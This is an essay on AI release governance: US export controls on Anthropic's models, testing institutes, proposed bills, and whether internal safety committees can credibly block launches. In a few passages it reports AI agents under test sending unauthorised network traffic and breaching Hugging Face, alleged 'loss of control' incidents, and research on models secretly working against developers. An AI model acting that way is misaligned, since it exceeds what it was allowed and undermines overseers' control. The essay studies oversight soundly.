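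On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, in a letter quoted by Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Anthropic's announcement covers both models, although S&P Global describes the restriction as only "partially reversed". In return, Anthropic had pledged to deal with the models' security risks and work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future ones, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Lutnick wrote publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable.

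The order also affected a model it did not cover. On 26 June Altman said that, at the government's request, OpenAI would first release GPT-5.6 Sol as a preview for partners approved by the administration. OpenAI objected to this becoming "the long-term default" but complied. No statute required the government's approval and no order against OpenAI is known, but a request was enough two weeks after a rival had lost its best model overnight. For a short time, the US government had something close to the power to approve or refuse frontier releases.

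### Whether the Fable order was lawful

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. As Lawfare explains, the requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation a new rule normally needs. The department had regularly sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Greenberg Traurig called the letter to Anthropic the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

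The fullest legal analysis, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, calls the legal basis for the order "novel and uncertain". The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but its restrictions covered nearly all foreigners and it didn't explain what military use the models would serve. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

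More fundamentally, a chatbot's answer may not be an export at all. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States "technology" or source code counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A Fable user receives only answers, not the model's weights or code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had said that potential access to a technology alone did not count as receiving it.

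The government's best reply is that people can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the rules exclude finished software from this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation doesn't seem to make every conversation with Fable an export. The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who handled the weights.

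A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the judge with little to decide. Anthropic complied from the start, so the case didn't test what would happen to a developer that refused.

The order was also unpredictable, because the government had published no test that a model had to pass. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted, and who would make that decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later testified that no other department had needed to approve the order. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical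 facts".

Still, the government showed that it could remove a model from public use within hours, faster than the European procedure would probably work. It could do so only because Fable ran on servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled.

### Government testing without a power to refuse

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Developers voluntarily give it early access to models, and its staff look for dangerous abilities and try to break the safeguards. They report what they find to the developer, which decides what to do about it. The British government said at the outset that the institute was not a regulator.

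The US AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it and its UK counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Neither institute can hold back a model under these agreements. Their influence comes from technical skill, access to secret information about threats, and the embarrassment a bad report could cause.

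Anthropic said the US government and the British institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The tests did not protect Anthropic from the order of 12 June. When a congresswoman asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the center as the part of the department that assesses models. A body with no power to block a release may therefore supply the evidence that another body uses to block one. This may make developers more careful about what they show their testers, or more eager to satisfy them before launch.

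Ten days before the Fable order, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up a testing scheme for models with advanced cyber abilities. The Treasury and two security agencies were to develop a classified benchmark within 60 days and decide which models were powerful enough to be covered. Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A clause quoted by Tech Policy Press rules out "a mandatory governmental licensing" scheme. Officials finalised the framework in August, but they had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

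Kessler made the scheme sound less voluntary. When asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The White House accord that six companies signed in September is also voluntary, but the government can still send another letter.

### State laws

California's SB 53, which the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and issue a report on each new frontier model by the time it launches, but they do not need anyone's approval to release it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, usually after a release. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable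 risk of critical harm and let the attorney general ask a court to intervene, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

New York legislators came closer to a ban in June 2025, when they passed a version of the RAISE Act that also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed this prohibition and brought the act closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that forbids companies to offer therapy by chatbot. The state can fine companies that violate it, but the law gives officials no authority over the release of the underlying model.

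California's attorney general may have more influence over OpenAI's launches through his agreement with its nonprofit than through SB 53, which relies on disclosure and penalties.

### Proposals in Congress

By the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring approval before release. The most direct attempt is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a powerful model before its first release and after any substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days to examine it for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and could take 30 more. The developer could generally launch only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but could also launch if the government missed its deadline,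 according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That exception would prevent a slow agency from blocking a harmless model indefinitely, but it would also let a dangerous model through if the NSA had too few staff to finish the review.

Other bills would let the government act only in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would allow the commerce secretary to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also describes a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, under which the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators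 were working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

Anthropic has written a bill that would make a repeat of the Fable order much harder. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that all other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend a model. A judge would be a useful check on weak evidence like the evidence Anthropic says it was shown in June. But the government would have to prove such a large danger before it could act, and the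 evidence might come mostly from the developer.

Some Democrats want to go much further. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. Laboratories would then need the agency's permission to work on advanced AI, and the worst offenders could face 20 years in prison, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a charter system, modelled on the supervision of national banks, that would require federal approval before any high-risk system is released. Her proposal is not yet a bill, and it doesn't define an "AI company", according to *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast,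 2026).

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills, and his executive order ruled out mandatory licensing. An emergency power probably has a better chance than a permission rule, because members of both parties already support the FRONTIER Act. Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, was rewriting it in November to override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes.

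## Whether a power to delay makes a safety promise believable

A developer that gives an outside body power over its launches is asking the public to trust those launches more than it would trust management's word alone. The reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The body can stop a release that management wants.
2. The body learns of every release in time.
3. It would use its power when it should.
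4. Outsiders can tell whether it did.
5. Therefore the public may take a launch as evidence that the body judged the risks acceptable.

The conclusion is modest, because the body may accept risks that much of the public would not. The argument still depends on every premise. For example, if nobody told the body about a model, the model's launch is not evidence of what the body would have decided.

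### Promises that are expensive to break

Any company can promise to be careful, so a promise alone doesn't help outsiders tell careful companies from careless ones. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), addresses this problem by examining *costly signals*. Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI, co-wrote it. A costly signal is a statement or action that the sender can't back down from without political, reputational or financial harm. It is more believable than an ordinary promise because a company that expects to break its word has a reason not to send it.

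CSET describes four kinds of costly signal. A sender *ties its hands* by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It incurs *sunk costs* at the start, for example by building test facilities, and *installment costs* later, for example by letting others keep checking its systems. *Reducible costs* also come at the start, but the sender can recover some of them. For example, a company's research into more interpretable models might also improve its products.

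Announcing a committee that can delay launches mainly commits the developer to future behaviour, and breaking that commitment hurts the developer only if somebody finds out. An actual delay costs much more. CSET's example is Anthropic, which gave up revenue it could not recover by holding back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. Such losses are large, according to the policy analyst Dean Ball (quoted in Willison, 2026), because a developer recovers much of a frontier model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up, and every week of delay shortens that period. Ball was criticising government limits on releases, but a delay ordered by a committee would cost just as much.

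However, a delay can also benefit the company. In 2026 Anthropic at first gave only selected customers access to its model Mythos, citing security risks. Lee (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that sceptics wondered whether the company lacked the capacity to serve everyone. Anthropic said safety was its only reason. Marcus notes in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the company's valuation jumped after it called the model too dangerous to release, and that it added guardrails and released the model two months later. None of this shows that Anthropic was insincere, but a delay is good evidence of a commitment to safety only if the company would have preferred to launch, and outsiders often can't tell whether it would have. An independent body's order to delay, against management's stated wishes, would be much clearer evidence.

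*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how a country with very powerful AI could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival. Two of the problems it describes also affect companies. Whoever makes a promise can later have different aims, because new people take charge or the current leaders change their minds. The gain from breaking the promise can also grow until it exceeds any loss they accepted when making it. A committee's one-week delay of a minor model is therefore little evidence of whether management would obey the committee over a model worth billions.

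### Whether the body can stop a launch

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a power to stop that nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". The paper would not count a power to request a delay, which is how Kolter has described his committee's power. Written rules can also look stronger than they are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 90% for board-level oversight, the joint highest score among 12 developers, nine of which scored 10% or less. The score is based on the board's written power to reverse decisions, which has no effect until the board uses it.

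A developer can answer this objection before a crisis. The committee could order a halt to a minor release as a drill while outside observers record who obeys and how long it takes. Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept such a test, or an honest statement that the company has neither used nor tested the power. OpenAI's signed agreement with California also makes its committee's power harder to dismiss as a mere claim.

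### Whether the body hears of every release in time

Such a body usually depends on managers to tell it what they plan to release. Microsoft's trial in India apparently went ahead without the joint board's approval, and by Murati's account GPT-4 Turbo went through the board because she doubted what Altman had told her. But a body can miss a release even if everyone is honest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the model versions a developer may have at once: previews for partners, models fine-tuned for one customer, copies of the weights in a customer's own data centre, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An accurate review of the best-known version can miss a more dangerous one.

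A developer can also change how a product behaves without changing the model, by connecting a new tool, relaxing a filter or sending some users' questions to a different model. Each change may look too small to report. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and the same must be true of a committee's approval.

Systems that only employees use are harder still to track because no customer can notice them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem for regulators, who need information about internal systems to oversee them but could get it only through oversight. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) concluded that nobody governed the internal use of models. OpenAI has since required a safety review before internal use, although its committee may not see every case. Internal systems also affect later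 launches, since employees can use them to build the next model.

Even a body that is told about a launch may be told too late to examine it properly. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones include which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. In May 2026 OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under test, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, the same month that agents breached Hugging Face. A part-time committee is unlikely to have understood it sooner than the people running the systems did.

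Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope the team had set in advance. Outsiders could take a growing gap between the two as a warning that checking was falling behind, but neither figure would measure safety, since a long review can still be a bad one.

The body does not have to rely on managers alone. A company's release software could block outside access to a model until an approval was recorded. Auditors could compare the body's list of reviews with records of how the company used its computing hardware, because a large unexplained use might come from a system that nobody had reported. If the body published a list of the models it had reviewed, anyone could check whether a publicly launched model was missing from it.

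Such a list would not expose an unreported private trial. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit could provide, and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level. So for now, a developer could give outsiders good reason to believe that the body had reviewed its major public launches, but not that it had seen everything.

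### Whether the body would refuse

A body with legal power and full information may still hesitate to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns for years, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A safety committee whose members also direct the developer has more reason to hesitate than a state regulator.

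Bank supervisors rely mostly on questions and warnings, which banks take seriously because an order may follow. A safety committee could likewise be effective without refusing many launches, but outsiders would then find it harder to tell an effective committee from a passive one.

### What outsiders can infer from silence

Kolter has not said whether any past release was held, so outsiders have little evidence beyond a list of launches. How much they can learn from a series of launches with no known holds depends on how often a hold would become public.

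The fictional developer Halden has launched 20 models since it set up a safety panel, and the public has never heard of the panel holding a launch. The panel is either a gatekeeper, which would hold 10% of launches, or a rubber stamp, which would hold none.

A body that approves every launch would never have a public hold. If the body instead held 10% of launches and every hold became public, the chance of 20 launches in a row without a public hold would be about 12% (0.9^20). If only a fifth of holds became public, each launch would have a 2% chance of a public hold, and the chance of 20 in a row without one would be about 67% (0.98^20).

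Suppose someone began by thinking the two kinds of panel equally likely.

| Share of holds that become public | Chance of 20 launches without a public hold, if the panel is real | Belief that the panel is real, after starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12% | 11% |
| A fifth | 67% | 40% |
| None | 100% | 50% |

When every hold becomes public, a run of launches with no reported holds is about eight times as likely with a rubber stamp as with a real gatekeeper. Belief that the panel is a real gatekeeper then falls to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 1), or about 11%. When only a fifth of holds become public, the same run is only one and a half times as likely with a rubber stamp, and belief falls to 40%. If no hold ever becomes public, outsiders learn nothing about the panel from the launches, so a weak panel avoids exposure and a strong one can't earn trust.

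In this example, a single public hold would show that the panel isn't a rubber stamp, provided the panel itself ordered the hold. OpenAI's public holds in 2026 don't meet that condition, because the company announced them as its own decisions.

The 10% is invented, and the calculation assumes that each launch has the same chance of a hold, whatever happened before. It also leaves out the panel's effect on Halden's plans. Defenders of these bodies often say that the prospect of a refusal makes engineers fix problems early. If it led Halden to fix four-fifths of the faults that would have caused a hold, the panel would hold only 2% of launches. Even if every hold became public, the chance of 20 launches without one would again be 67%, so an effective panel can leave the same public record as a secretive one.

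Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a better measure, the number of decisions that changed after someone challenged them. It would capture a panel's early influence. Even a high count of holds is ambiguous, since it may reflect a vigilant panel or careless engineers.

### Candour, mandate and law

There are good reasons to keep a panel's discussions and technical evidence private, but they are much weaker reasons to hide its decision or the fact that it made one. An engineer may admit a doubt in a private meeting that a lawyer would remove from a public document. Evidence of a dangerous ability may also help someone misuse the model, and Brundage and colleagues accept that developers should keep many details secret. Public scores can distort judgement too. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients, and a panel that wanted to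 look strict might similarly delay harmless models.

Others object that such bodies are unelected and slow down useful products. During a delay, people go without a model that might help them find software flaws or treat a disease. CBS News reported that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks the companies should manage any safety risks themselves. But the public doesn't elect chief executives either. Marcus asks in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* whether anyone would want Altman to decide alone on releasing a model that could enable a massive biological or cyber attack.

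That reply shows only that a committee has as much right to decide as the executive it restrains. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) goes further by proposing a board for a single national AI project, with power from an act of Congress to permit or forbid the project's actions. The board would make lower-risk, reversible decisions by simple majority and potentially irreversible ones by a larger majority. Unlike a private committee, it would at least give voters a say, through the lawmakers who could change its powers.

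The most damaging objection is that only law can bind a developer that no longer wants to keep its promise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that self-reporting is the only check on developers' voluntary commitments, and that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) expects voluntary information-sharing with the US government to prove insufficient as openness becomes more expensive. Even Rosenbacke and colleagues, who favour starting with voluntary steps, concede that a contract is weakest in the cases that matter most, because a laboratory facing an expensive halt can withdraw from it or move the work elsewhere.

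Companies have a mixed record on earlier promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, but the average was 53%, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights. The scores depend on what the companies disclosed, so a zero may mean that a company kept its promise but didn't report it. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, and the same problem affects any promise that only the company reports on.

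Legal enforcement often comes after the harm. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegations that ITPro quotes concern incidents and company culture, not a launch that the safety committee had opposed. A committee can act before a launch, but it may need a court to make management obey. If a developer wrote its committee's powers into its published safety framework, California could presumably enforce them under SB 53.

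### What developers could publish, and the costs

A public charter would answer the six questions that largely determine a body's power over releases. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar document, which they call a governance map, and argue that a laboratory could publish one on its own without revealing what its models can do. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea. But a charter would also show people whom to pressure, give opponents wording to use in a lawsuit and leave the company less freedom in an emergency.

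The charter would not show whether anyone followed it, so the body should also record a decision before each launch, with the date, the exact model and features, any conditions and the name of the person responsible. Under the scheme Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, the public would learn who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The evidence and the challengers' names would stay private so that junior employees could object safely.

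The named person may choose the decision that is easiest to defend, so later reviewers should ask whether the decision was reasonable given the information available at the time, as well as whether it turned out well. The paperwork would also burden small developers most, because they have fewer people to do it. A short form for small trials and minor features would reduce that burden.

Twice a year, the body could publish how many releases it reviewed, how many changed after a challenge, how many it held and whether management complied. Competitors would learn less about launch plans from these totals than from immediate announcements, but the totals would be less useful to someone deciding whether to trust a recent launch. Members could also inflate the number of changes by objecting to trivial details.

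Someone outside the company would have to check that these records were complete. Such access costs money and creates another way for secrets to leak, but OpenAI has already allowed it for a different purpose. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four groups it has admitted, including Apollo Research, which will study whether models could secretly work against their developers.

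*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms between OpenAI and Apollo that would partly suit an audit of a safety committee. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report that.

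The rules on how assessors talk to staff would have to change. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Under that rule, an employee who knew that management had hidden a release from the committee could not discuss it with the auditor until the company was involved.
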